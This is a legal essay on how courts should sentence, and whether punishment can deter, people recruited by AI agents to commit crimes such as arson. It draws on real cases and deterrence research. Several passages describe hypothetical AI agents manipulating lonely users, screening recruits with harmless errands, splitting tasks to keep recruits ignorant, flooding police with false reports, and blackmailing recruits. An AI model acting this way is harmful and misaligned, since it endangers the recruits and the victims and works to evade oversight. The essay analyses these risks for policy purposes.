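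Judges can avoid this result because the federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025) confirms that a judge may still sentence outside the guideline range because of the defendant's circumstances. The Commission could solve the problem more reliably by extending its rule for drug couriers to other offences.

People recruited by an AI may also have less to offer investigators. Someone who worked for a human gang can earn a shorter sentence by informing on its leader. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) notes that the latest changes kept this reduction, which is in section 5K1.1. But the reduction is for help in investigating or prosecuting "another person". If the agent acted alone, Finn could hand over every message he received and still not qualify, although a judge could take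 his help into account in other ways.

### Whether manipulation by an AI should mitigate more

A defence lawyer could argue that a recruit manipulated by an AI deserves a larger sentence reduction than one manipulated by a person. An AI agent can talk to him all night, remember every weakness he has mentioned, and use whatever worked on thousands of other people. Most adults have learned to distrust a charming stranger who asks for favours, but few have practice distrusting a companion app that has seemed harmless for months. On this view, giving in to an AI shows less about the recruit's character than giving in to a person would.

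The prosecution could reply that software is easier to refuse. If Finn had said no, he would not have had to face an angry friend, and he could have deleted the app. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people are less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, although it concerns orders at work, not affection. And if courts reduced sentences specifically for AI manipulation, human planners would have a reason to recruit through chatbots, since they could tell recruits to expect lighter sentences.

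A recruit's susceptibility to manipulation may count both for and against him. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to commit arson may be less to blame than someone who thought of it himself, but he may also be more likely to do it again if another chatbot prompts him to. A judge who reduces his sentence because of the manipulation might reasonably add conditions to his release, such as supervision of his use of companion apps.

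The better rule is to ignore whether the manipulator was human and look at what it did. If two lonely men received the same messages over the same months, one from a confidence trickster and the other from a program, it would be unfair to give them different sentences. Constant contact, false intimacy and deliberate use of a person's grief or debts should all count in mitigation. They may be more common when the manipulator is an AI, in which case its recruits will get larger reductions on average without a special rule. A recruit's share of the blame is the same whether or not anyone else can be punished, so the lack of a human planner is not a reason to reduce his sentence, though the defence might argue that it is.

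### Sentences for Ben, Eli and Finn

On the original facts Ben is not guilty, so a court cannot sentence him, however careless he seems after the guard's death. If he knew about the fuel and the fire, an English judge should treat him as a minor participant in the arson. A federal judge might have less freedom, because arson of a building used in interstate commerce carries a minimum of five years for principals and accessories alike, and the "safety valve" exception to minimum sentences covers only drug offences. Ben could get below five years by helping to convict Finn. Otherwise a prosecutor would have to choose another charge. But under the federal sentencing guidelines, a defendant convicted of a much less serious offence than he committed should not ordinarily also get a reduction for his minor role.

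Eli is guilty of arson even though his companion encouraged him. In England, the starting point for a planned fire that does very serious damage is four years if the charge does not involve danger to life. Under the sentencing guideline, involvement through exploitation indicates lower culpability, so his lawyer should show the judge how the companion used his loneliness. But the judge in Chail's case reduced the sentence by only about a sixth for psychosis and made no separate reduction for the chatbot. Eli was infatuated but not ill, so a judge who gave him a much larger reduction would need to explain why.

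Finn has the weakest mitigation, since he acted for money and nobody deceived him about the job. If his fire killed the guard, he is probably guilty of manslaughter. The English starting point is 12 years if he should have seen a high risk of death or serious injury, but it could be six if the agent had given him good reason to think the building was empty. He did not organise anything or recruit anyone, so the judge should not treat him as the leader merely because there is no human leader to sentence. If he had refused four times and the agent had worn him down over three weeks, he would deserve a somewhat shorter sentence than a man who agreed at once.

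## What punishment has done to other disposable recruits

A judge who sentences Finn will aim partly to discourage others from taking similar jobs. Nobody has figures yet on people recruited by an AI. But smugglers, fraudsters, gangs, hostile governments and terrorist groups have long used people they considered disposable, and courts have often punished those people severely while the planners went unpunished. Researchers know a good deal about how punishment affects crime in general, less about how it affects drug couriers, and very little about how it affects people who lend out bank accounts or start fires for strangers online.

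### Why the chance of being caught matters most

The American criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work by the US Justice Department's research institute, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler's later review (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second and its severity last.

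After the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the city. Because the choice of streets had nothing to do with ordinary crime, this allowed an unusually good test of whether police presence reduces crime. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks and hardly changed one or two blocks away.

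Longer sentences have had smaller effects. Under California's "three strikes" law, a person with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years for any further felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had also stood trial for two serious offences but were convicted of only one. Those with two strikes were arrested about 17 to 20% less often. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2% at that point.

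Durlauf and Nagin tentatively concluded that long mandatory sentences are hard to justify as a deterrent, and that governments could probably reduce crime by moving money from prisons to police. Severity may have so little effect partly because people don't know the penalties. Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large American counties and found no link between how harshly people thought local courts punished crime and how harshly those courts actually punished it.

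Most of this research concerns people who chose their own crimes, usually near their homes. A recruit may get a single offer from a stranger and have a day to decide. He may also rely on the planner to judge the risk, and the planner has a motive to understate it.

### Drug couriers and Singapore's death penalty

The criminologist Jennifer Fleetwood interviewed couriers in prisons in Quito, Ecuador, where many foreigners were serving sentences for smuggling cocaine. Boyfriends, friends and acquaintances had recruited many of them. Some wanted money for debts or for their children, and others had agreed to go and then faced threats when they tried to back out. Many did not know how much they were carrying, or even which drug, because the owner of the drugs had decided both. Like every study of convicted couriers, hers could not include people whom the penalties had deterred.

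The most heated debate about deterring drug couriers concerns Singapore, where importing more than 15 grams of pure heroin can lead to a death sentence. Singaporean courts presume that a person who possessed drugs knew what they were, so a courier who says he was deceived has to prove it.

Singapore's government relies heavily on surveys. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Large Majority of People in the Region Agree That Singapore’s Strict Laws* (2025) describes an online survey of 12,000 people in six cities that send many visitors to Singapore. It found that 86.8% knew that trafficking a substantial amount of drugs could bring the death penalty, 84.2% believed that the penalty deterred traffickers, and 82.5% thought it a better deterrent than life imprisonment.

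These answers are about other people's behaviour. Hardly any of the 12,000 respondents will ever be asked to carry heroin, and they can believe that hanging deters traffickers and be wrong. The survey also found that 89.6% thought traffickers in Singapore were likely to be caught. If few people take the job, fear of being caught at the border could explain it as well as fear of being hanged.

A 2021 study for the ministry came closer to surveying the right people, because it sampled places that most of the arrested traffickers had come from. It found that 87% of respondents believed the death penalty deterred people from trafficking substantial amounts of drugs, according to a news report reposted by Nessuno tocchi Caino (2024), an Italian group that campaigns against the death penalty. Another report, Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Singapore*, notes that the minister did not name the places, which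 makes the sample hard for outsiders to assess. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Unveiling Singapore's Death Penalty Discourse* (2024) argues more generally that the ministry's methods and interpretations do not support its claims.

The ministry's one piece of evidence about behaviour is that the average weight of opium per trafficker fell by 66% in the four years after Singapore introduced a mandatory death penalty for trafficking more than 1,200 grams. So someone responded to the law, but it may have been the planners rather than the couriers. A planner who used to send 4,000 grams with one courier could send 1,000 grams with each of four. The average weight would fall by 75%, but the same amount of opium would arrive and four people would risk prison instead of one.

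The US National Academy of Sciences, quoted by NIJ, found research on executions for murder "uninformative" about whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or leaves them unchanged.

Since 2013, Singaporean judges have been able to spare people who only carried drugs from the death penalty, but usually only if prosecutors certify that they gave substantial help in disrupting trafficking. Couriers can't offer much help if the planners told them little. Nagaenthran Dharmalingam, a Malaysian with an IQ of 69, carried about 43 grams of heroin into Singapore strapped to his thigh. Prosecutors did not certify him, and he was hanged in 2022. The courts held that he had understood what he was doing. Even so, a man with his IQ is probably worse than most people at weighing a distant risk against a demand made in person.

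The Netherlands tried nearly the opposite policy. From late 2003, officers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport searched everyone arriving on certain flights from the Caribbean and South America. At first they confiscated the drugs and released many people with smaller amounts instead of prosecuting them, because the prisons were full. The number of couriers on those flights dropped considerably. Near-certain detection seems to have achieved this without long sentences, perhaps because the planners stopped buying the tickets. Some traffickers switched to other airports, so Europe as a whole gained less than Schiphol did.

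### Money mules

A money mule lets criminals move stolen money through his bank account. A thief with someone's banking password can't safely send the money to himself, since the bank could trace the payment and reverse it. He sends it to the mule, who withdraws it in cash or wires it abroad and keeps a share. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the first payment back from the mule's account, but the mule cannot recover what he sent on. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley point out that the mule is therefore often the one robbed. They also argue that thieves have far more stolen passwords than mules to use them with. If so, losing a mule hurts the planner more than losing a courier does.

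Some recruiters advertise for a "payment agent" at a fake company. Others start an online romance and eventually ask for help with a transfer, and still others offer students a few hundred pounds for the use of their bank accounts. The students usually have some idea that the money comes from crime, but people drawn in through a romance may not.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinates a yearly operation against mules and publishes the totals. Police and banks identified 18,351 mules in 2021, 8,755 in 2022 and 10,759 in 2023, and police made 1,803, 2,469 and 1,013 arrests in those years. The number identified fell by more than half in 2022, when arrests rose. That number depends on how many banks take part and how hard they look, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether anyone turned down an offer.

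The United States has relied more on warnings. Federal agencies write to thousands of suspected mules to tell them that they are moving stolen money and could be prosecuted. The agencies charge only a few of them. This is a sensible way to treat people who may not know what they are doing. The published totals count the letters sent but not the recipients who stopped, though agencies could test the letters' effect fairly easily by delaying some of them at random.

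There is better evidence about "booter" sites, which let customers, often teenagers, pay a few dollars to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. A 2019 study of five years of these attacks, by Ben Collier and colleagues, found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. When police closed many of the sites and arrested some of the people running them, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency also bought search advertisements warning young people that the attacks were illegal. While the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, although attacks on American ones continued to rise. Some other difference between the two countries may explain this, and a teenager who buys an attack has gone looking for it, unlike most mules. Still, the advertisements reached people as they were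 deciding whether to buy an attack, which newspaper reports of court sentences seldom do.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

On 20 March 2024 a group of young men set fire to two warehouses in Leyton, east London. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) are probably the fullest English account of how a distant planner finds people for such a job.

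The planner was the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation controlled by the Russian state and banned in Britain as a terrorist organisation. Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with over 500,000 subscribers, carried at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to act against Ukraine's supporters. Volunteers were to contact an account called Privet Bot. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicester, joined a Wagner chat group in June 2023 and was soon in touch with Privet Bot, which offered him money for "missions".

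Earl offered the warehouse job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. The businesses in the warehouses were targets because they sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine, but Earl was the only one of the five who knew this. Someone had told Reeves that the fire was an attack on a "bad person".

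The men bought petrol on the way. Rose poured it and lit it while Mensah streamed the scene live to Earl. A lorry driver who had been in his cab tried to put the fire out, and residents had to leave flats five metres from the warehouse wall. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage, but nobody was hurt.

Earl's contacts complained that the job had been clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Mensah said he had been promised £20,000, but there is no evidence that he got it.

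| Defendant | What he knew of the Russian link | Main offences | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl, 20 | Knew before the fire | Aggravated arson; preparing attacks for a foreign power; drug dealing | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
| Reeves, 22 | Learned afterwards and went on plotting | Aggravated arson; agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
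| Mensah, 21 | Learned afterwards and considered more work | Aggravated arson | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Rose, 21 | Did not know until after the fire | Aggravated arson; carrying a knife | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Asmena, 19 | Did not know until after the fire | Aggravated arson | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Ashton Evans, 19 | Knew of the attack in advance but took no part | Failing to report information about terrorism; drug dealing | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |

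Aggravated arson here means committing arson while being reckless about endangering life. Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to it, and a jury convicted the other three. The jury acquitted the driver because it was not sure he knew what the others were doing. Evans was a customer of Earl's and had discussed Earl's work for Wagner with him.

Cheema-Grubb rejected the defence's argument that Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena should not receive longer sentences for a terrorist purpose they had known nothing about. She gave the example of a thief who steals a locked case for a fee without caring what it holds. His crime is graver, she said, if the case contains medicine that a very ill person needs than if it contains somebody's lunch. In her view, section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020 applies the same reasoning to terrorism. She treated the terrorist connection as a moderate aggravating factor for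 these four men, reduced by their ignorance. They must also serve their full custodial terms for the arson.

A recruit's ignorance of the plan can therefore protect him from conviction in England, but if he is guilty of something, he can still get a longer sentence. The prospect of a longer sentence cannot deter people from helping with terrorism they don't know about. It could make them more wary of committing crimes for anonymous clients, but only if they know about the rule, and few people outside the courts will.

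Cheema-Grubb wanted the sentences for Earl, Reeves and Evans to send "a clear and unequivocal signal" to other potential recruits. The men's messages suggest that such a signal would have had limited effect on them. Reeves boasted to a friend that he had the kind of work that could lead to a terrorism prosecution, and he kept discussing it. Earl sent Evans a video of a home-made device for an attack in Mayfair, and Evans offered to get it done for £25,000. Earl then told him that the target was a wine shop with homes above it. They agreed that every spy agency would be looking for whoever did it, but went on to discuss explosives and how long Evans would have to get away. Evans did ask whether a fire would do instead, and said that if people were hurt it would be "terror" level serious, so the likely reaction may have influenced which crime he would consider. However, he told the police he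 had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad cocaine, and he never carried out an attack.

Nobody has measured whether the sentences deterred other recruits. Wagner could have lost its whole London group and still started fires elsewhere. Ten days after the Leyton fire, someone burned a warehouse in Spain belonging to one of the same companies, and Earl was already looking for people to burn another in the Czech Republic. Both events came before the first arrests in London, so they do not show that punishment failed.

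A second English case resembles Finn's even more closely, because nobody knows who the planner was. LBC's *Two men jailed over arson attacks targeting Keir Starmer* reports that a Telegram user called El Money offered Roman Lavrynovych, a construction worker, £3,000 in cryptocurrency to start fires, provided he filmed them and they made the news. In May 2025 he burned a car the prime minister had once owned and attacked two houses, including one the prime minister still owned. Lavrynovych said El Money had threatened him, but the jury rejected this. The judge called him a "pawn" who was short of money and sometimes could not feed himself properly, and jailed him for seven years. Another man, Stanislav Carpiuc, received two years for his part. Police have found no evidence connecting the El Money account to any person, group or government. The fires were five months before the Leyton sentences,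 so those sentences could not have deterred Lavrynovych.

### Violence for hire and children too young to punish

Some gangs take orders for shootings and bombings and find strangers online to carry them out, which Europol calls "violence as a service". In April 2025 Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM with police from Sweden and several other countries. In its first six months the taskforce arrested 193 people, of whom 63 had carried out or planned attacks, 84 had recruited others, 40 had provided support and six had ordered the violence. Investigators can therefore catch many recruiters, but they catch very few of the people who order the attacks. The arrest figures do not show whether the gangs carried out fewer attacks.

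Swedish gangs have recruited children partly because, until September 2026, courts could not sentence anyone for a crime committed before age 15. Mediafax's *Suedia rupe barierele*, a Romanian news report, quotes the justice minister as saying that 52 children under 15 were involved in court cases over murder or attempted murder in 2025.

In one of the best-known cases, a 13-year-old boy shot and wounded six people on a street of bars in Gävle, Sweden, in October 2025. Omni's *Tingsrätten* (2026) reports that investigators think people linked to the Foxtrot gang gave him instructions and support. A Swedish court can hold a hearing to establish what a child did even if it cannot punish him. The district court found that the boy had committed six serious assaults, but it was not sure that he had meant to kill, because he said he had deliberately aimed low. He must pay his victims damages and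 will receive no other penalty.

The government first proposed lowering the age of criminal responsibility to 13 for serious crimes. CTV News' *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14* says most of the 126 bodies the government consulted opposed this, including the police and the prison service. Some critics feared that gangs would recruit younger children instead, according to Sega's *Швеция иска деца на 13 г. да носят наказателна отговорност*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a BBC report. Ministers withdrew the bill in June 2026 for lack of votes, as The Peninsula reported, and proposed 14 instead.

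Parliament passed that version on 13 August by 281 votes to 66. NRK's *SVT* (2026) lists murder, aggravated rape and serious weapons offences among the crimes the law covers. Parliament also raised the maximum sentence to 18 years for offenders under 18. The temporary law came into force on 10 September 2026. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2026), the amending act in Sweden's official law gazette, the age of criminal responsibility returns to 15 on 10 September 2031. Nova's *Швеция планира и 13-годишните тийнейджъри да носят наказателна отговорност* (2026), a Bulgarian broadcaster's report from late September, says the government still wanted 13 but faced strong resistance.

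Denmark tried a similar change in July 2010, when it lowered its age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14, but reversed it less than two years later. Anna Piil Damm and colleagues compared 14-year-olds before and after the reform and found that it did not deter them from crime. The 14-year-olds prosecuted under the new rule were more likely to reoffend than those who had avoided prosecution, and they did worse at school. Few of these teenagers were working for gangs. A lower age might have a different effect on Swedish gangs that choose boys because they are exempt from punishment, since it gives the gangs a reason to stop choosing boys of that age. But the gangs could then choose a 13-year-old, like the boy in Gävle, whom the new law would not have covered either.

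The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, claims that gang shootings have fallen by 75% during his four years in office. Mediafax reports a smaller fall in deaths, from 62 people shot dead in 2022 to 44 in 2025. Both declines came before the change in the age of criminal responsibility, so they are not evidence that the change works. Nova reports that gangs recruited more children over the same period, as one would expect if tougher policing of adults moved some of the work to people the courts could not punish.

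The old system was not working well either. According to Mediafax, Sweden's national auditors found that nine out of ten young gang members held in youth homes later reoffended. Social workers in Gävle now try to reach children aged 10 to 12 before the gangs do, and visit the places where recruiters look for them. A 20-year-old told Nova that such visits, and the conversations with his parents that followed, had kept him out of crime. His account is believable, but one success chosen for a television report can't show how often the method works.

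### Terrorist recruits

The threat of prison cannot deter a suicide bomber who expects to die in the attack. Ariel Merari, an Israeli psychologist, compared 15 Palestinians caught before they could blow themselves up with 12 other militants and 14 organisers of suicide attacks. Many of the 15 had dependent or avoidant personalities and found it hard to refuse people in authority, and some showed signs of being suicidal. The organisers seldom had these traits. The group was small, and people who fail to carry out an attack may differ from those who succeed. But if Merari is right, the organisers picked people who were easy to pressure and kept themselves out of danger.

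Israel has tried to deter such people by threatening their families. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied its demolition of Palestinian homes between 2000 and 2005. When the army destroyed the homes of suicide bombers and other attackers, fewer suicide attackers came from the same district, though the effect faded with time. When it destroyed houses because of where they stood, the number of suicide attackers rose. An Israeli military committee concluded in 2005 that punitive demolitions did more harm than good, and the army largely stopped them until 2014. Even if the short-term benefit is real, the policy takes homes from relatives who may have done nothing, and no criminal court in England or the United States could do that.

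Harsh measures can also produce more recruits. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte compared six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland, including internment without trial. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, led to fewer attacks, and the evidence more often pointed to a backlash.

Exit programmes try to persuade people to leave extremist groups. David Webber and colleagues followed about 600 former members of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and found that extremist attitudes fell more among those who went through a full rehabilitation programme than among those who received very little rehabilitation. The researchers measured attitudes but not attacks, and the army had already destroyed the Tigers, so the men had no organisation to rejoin. In Belgium, Thomas Renard found that under 5% of convicted jihadists returned to terrorism, but most had not been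 through a special programme, and he could not say how much of the low rate was due to prison.

Disrupting the recruiters' channels may be more useful. In November 2019 Europol and Telegram removed many accounts belonging to Islamic State supporters. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter found that the group's Telegram channels then survived for less time and spread material less widely. Supporters tried other apps, with limited success. The researchers counted channels and posts, so the number of people who would otherwise have joined is unknown.

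### The ignorant, the desperate and the willing

In April 1986 security staff at Heathrow found a bomb in the bag of Anne-Marie Murphy, a pregnant Irishwoman about to fly to Israel. Her fiancé, Nezar Hindawi, had hidden it there, and it would have killed her and everyone else on board. Prosecutors did not charge her, and Hindawi was sentenced to 45 years. No penalty could have deterred Murphy, because she did not know she was carrying a bomb. The airline's staff saved her life by questioning her. Punishing unwitting recruits could at most make other people more careful about what they agree to carry, and no study of couriers or mules has measured whether it does.

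Desperate recruits do know, but they may have a more urgent reason to go ahead. In October 1990 the IRA took the family of Patsy Gillespie hostage and forced him to drive a bomb to an army checkpoint near Derry, where it killed him and five soldiers. A longer sentence for driving the van would have made no difference to him. Most desperate recruits have more choice, and some probably refuse because of the penalties, but researchers have mainly interviewed those who accepted. In 2008 Ecuador pardoned more than 2,000 small-scale drug couriers, and supporters of the pardon reported that fewer than 1% reoffended. This suggests that long sentences are not needed to stop these people from reoffending, although many were foreigners who then went home, where Ecuador would not have heard about a new offence. The figure also doesn't show whether the pardon made it easier for planners to recruit other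 couriers. Some planners reacted to Singapore's weight limits or the searches at Schiphol by changing the loads or the routes, and went on using couriers.

General research on deterrence is most useful for understanding willing recruits such as Earl. Some of them would probably refuse a job if they expected the police to arrest them within a week, and a few would refuse because of a longer sentence. But in the Leyton case, the police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and he had spent those weeks arranging the next attack. A fair test of deterrence would require information that only the planners have: how many people Privet Bot approached before and after the trial, how many refused, and whether it found someone else in another country.

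## Whether punishment can deter when an AI picks the recruits

Under the usual economic account of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a person turns down a criminal job if his perceived chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss he would suffer from it, exceeds his expected gain. Suppose an AI agent offers Finn $2,000 to start a fire. He thinks he has a 2% chance of going to prison, and he would pay $50,000 to stay out. The risk is equivalent to losing $1,000, which is less than the $2,000 he would gain, so he takes the job.

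If Parliament doubled the sentence and he dreaded it twice as much, the cost would rise to $2,000 and he might accept or refuse. If he came to believe that the police catch one arsonist in ten, the cost would rise to $5,000 and he would refuse. Most people refuse out of conscience before making this calculation, so the comparison matters only for people who would consider the job.

A heavier sentence changes only one of these figures, and many recruits go ahead because of a different one. Ana saw no crime in photographing a gate, so she put her chance of punishment at zero, and even a life sentence would not have deterred her. If the agent threatened to have Dev's brother stabbed, Dev knew he was taking a risk, but he stood to gain his brother's life. Rent arrears have a similar but weaker effect. If a chatbot has convinced Eli that terrorists will release poison gas from the warehouse at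 dawn, he may have every figure wrong, and may expect the police to thank him. The remaining recruits, like Finn, know what the job is and are free to refuse it. A longer sentence could stop them, but only if they were already close to refusing.

### How an agent finds people who will say yes

Human recruiters also look for the ignorant, the desperate and the greedy, but an agent can search for them with far less effort. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites clients to let their AI agent choose the worker. Futurism's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* describes an agent that reportedly emailed quite a few of about 70 candidates before picking one man to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's anonymous operators admitted stepping in a few times, but said they had too many applicants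 to manage closely.

Dubious jobs attract applicants too. Among the listings Mehta and Deshkumar studied, one asking people to open email accounts for somebody else had 87 applications from 841 views, and one asking for help with a login code had 79 applications. Applying is easier than going through with a job, and these were small frauds, so the figures are weak evidence of how people would respond to a request to commit arson. But they do suggest that an agent could often wait for recruits to come to it.

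The AI can then test them by sending out a few odd but harmless errands, and soon learn who follows instructions without asking why, who argues and who complains to the site. The tests may cost nothing. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

An agent can also keep trying. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when WIRED journalist Reece Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers, an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Rogers was repelled, so clumsy persistence can put people off. But in some experiments AI has been more persuasive than skilled humans, and an agent loses little when one candidate stops replying.

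The average effect of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to whether it will deter the people an agent recruits. Even if a sentence would deter 99 people in 100, an agent that can find the hundredth can still hire someone. Heavier sentences also give the planner a reason to split the work into smaller tasks, so that recruits don't know they are helping with a crime and have no punishment to fear. A law aimed at Finn could therefore shift jobs from people like him to people like Ana.

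### Five recruits and the risk of a report

Suppose an AI agent needs five recruits and 1% of the people it approaches accept, so it has to approach about 500. If heavier penalties cut acceptance to 0.25%, a much larger effect than research on sentence length would suggest, the agent can still fill all five places by approaching about 2,000 people, which is little extra work for software.

The extra approaches expose it, though. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting the offer to somebody who acts on it, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody does so is:

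0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 before the change

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14 after it

The agent still finds enough recruits despite the penalties, but the penalties have made it much more likely that someone warns the police before the fire.

These figures treat 500 and 2,000 as fixed, but a lucky agent would find its five recruits sooner. We can allow for luck by counting only the people who accept or report, and leaving out those who delete the message. Before the change, ten people accept for every one who reports, so each response has a 10/11 chance of being an acceptance. The chance of five acceptances before any report is (10/11)⁵, or about 62%. After the change, 2.5 people accept for every one who reports, and the chance drops to (2.5/3.5)⁵, or about 19%. This drop is slightly smaller than in the earlier figures, but still large.

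The result depends on how common reporting is compared with accepting:

expected reports = recruits needed × reporting rate ÷ acceptance rate

That gives an average of half a report before the change and two after it. Making people four times as likely to report would expose the plan about as much as making them a quarter as likely to accept. The table shows the simpler calculation for other cases.

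| Recruits needed | Share who accept | Share whose report leads to action | People approached | Chance of no such report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 500 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 14% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 400 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.005% | 2,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 2,000 | 61% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.4% | 500 | 13% |

Heavier penalties are much less effective when the agent needs only one recruit. One arsonist can burn down a warehouse, and even with the heavier penalties, the agent has a 67% chance of finding one before anyone raises the alarm.

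They also do little if the police rarely follow up reports. In the fifth row, the police follow up only one report in 20, and the chance of escape rises back to 90%. A duty officer who hears that an anonymous account offered somebody money for "a night's work" may reasonably put more urgent cases first. An agent could make this worse by sending the police thousands of false reports. If people don't know whom to tell, the chance of a report is zero and the agent can approach any number of them.

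The agent can also cancel the effect by first testing people with harmless errands. If the errands help it find a group in which 5% will accept, it needs to make only 100 criminal offers to fill its five places, which gives it a 90% chance of avoiding a report.

All the rates are invented, and real people do not decide independently. A worker who posts a suspicious message on a forum might alert hundreds of others, unless the agent has written to each of them differently. The arithmetic still helps in judging proposals, because a measure that makes people less willing to accept may also make them less willing to report.

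### Strict liability for recruits

Krook proposes making recruits and users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what the defendant knew. His introduction and conclusion are the only places where he suggests this for recruits. In the body of the paper, he argues for a milder duty to take reasonable care that an AI agent is not giving unlawful orders. His example is a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money without making any checks. A careful worker who asks sensible questions but believes a clever lie would have met this duty, yet she would still be guilty under strict liability.

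The case for strict liability is that an AI agent depends on recruits not asking questions, and fear of conviction might make them ask. If people heard that a court could convict someone like Ana, they would no longer assume they had no chance of being punished.

But asking helps only if it can reveal something. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), the Privy Council quashed the conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore despite an order forbidding him to enter, because nobody had shown that he could have known of the order. The judges saw no point in strict liability unless the people it covers can do something to obey the law. Ana could ask why the client wants the photograph, and the AI agent could reply that it works for an estate agent. To check, she would have to investigate a stranger for a $25 job.

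Poor workers would bear most of the punishment. Someone who needs the money for food cannot turn down every anonymous client, while better-off people rarely see the listings. A "common knowledge" standard could also convict a migrant who reads the job description in his third language and has never seen a news story about AI agents.

Supporters could reply that English law already imposes strict liability on people who are not rich. In *Harrow London Borough Council v Shah* (1999), the High Court held that newsagents could be guilty of selling a lottery ticket to a child under 16 even though their assistant reasonably thought he was old enough. Supporters could also make the stronger point that the victims of these crimes may be poor too. The night guard was probably no better off than Ana, which is a good reason to protect him. But convicting Ana protects other guards only if it changes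 what people in her position do. A newsagent can ask for proof of age and spread the cost of a fine over thousands of sales, but someone in Ana's position can do nothing comparable.

Strict liability could also make the agent's work easier. At present, if Ana sees the burned warehouse on the news, she can take her messages to the police without confessing to anything. Under strict liability, she would be giving them evidence of her own crime. If reporting fell by three-quarters along with acceptance, the chance that nobody reports would go back to 61% (sixth row of the table). The agent could also blackmail every recruit it had tricked once. It could truthfully write to Ana, "You have already committed a crime. Do the next job or I will send the police your photograph."

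A defence of reasonable care is a compromise between strict liability and requiring proof of knowledge. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person charged with a regulatory offence such as pollution should normally avoid conviction if he proves that he took reasonable care. A legislature could similarly require workers to take reasonable care to find out who is behind a task. For example, a worker might have to ask for the client's name and purpose before photographing the entrance to a private building, and would have a defence if the answer was plausible.

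The agent would often lie, but its answer would be on record, and an odd answer might prompt a report. But if failing to ask were a crime, the law would mostly catch people who forgot to ask about a harmless $10 job. It would be fairer and easier for the website to ask the client and show the worker the answer. For recruits, the existing rules on knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness should stay as they are.

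### Users and safeguards

Krook has a better case against users, for a reason he doesn't give. An agent cannot choose its user the way it can choose its recruits, so it cannot search for the one user in a hundred whom penalties fail to deter. A user can also reduce the danger. The owner of the storage company could have capped the agent's spending, required his approval before it hired anyone, or read its messages.

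Krook compares the user of an AI agent to someone who keeps a dangerous animal. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species has to pay for damage it does even if he was careful. Krook would apply a similar rule to users who knew that their agent was dangerous, for instance because it lacked safeguards, and he accepts that it would not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before. However, liability under the 1971 Act is civil. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a closer comparison, because it makes the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control guilty of an offence without proof of fault. But in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of a man whose dog attacked police officers after they had broken down his door, because nothing he did or failed to do had contributed to the attack.

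For users, a sensible law would combine compensation for victims with an offence of failing to take reasonable precautions. If an owner gave an agent access to his bank account, didn't check on it for a month, and the agent recruited someone to set a fire, the law would hold him liable without convicting him of arson. It could not be enforced against a user whom nobody can identify.

Krook also proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass a developer's safeguards on a model, often called jailbreaking. He admits this could burden people who do it for research, but thinks it would strengthen compliance with safety rules. The offence might reduce the number of agents recruiting for crimes, and it would let the police arrest a user before the agent had hired anybody, but it would not affect anyone's decision to take a job from an agent.

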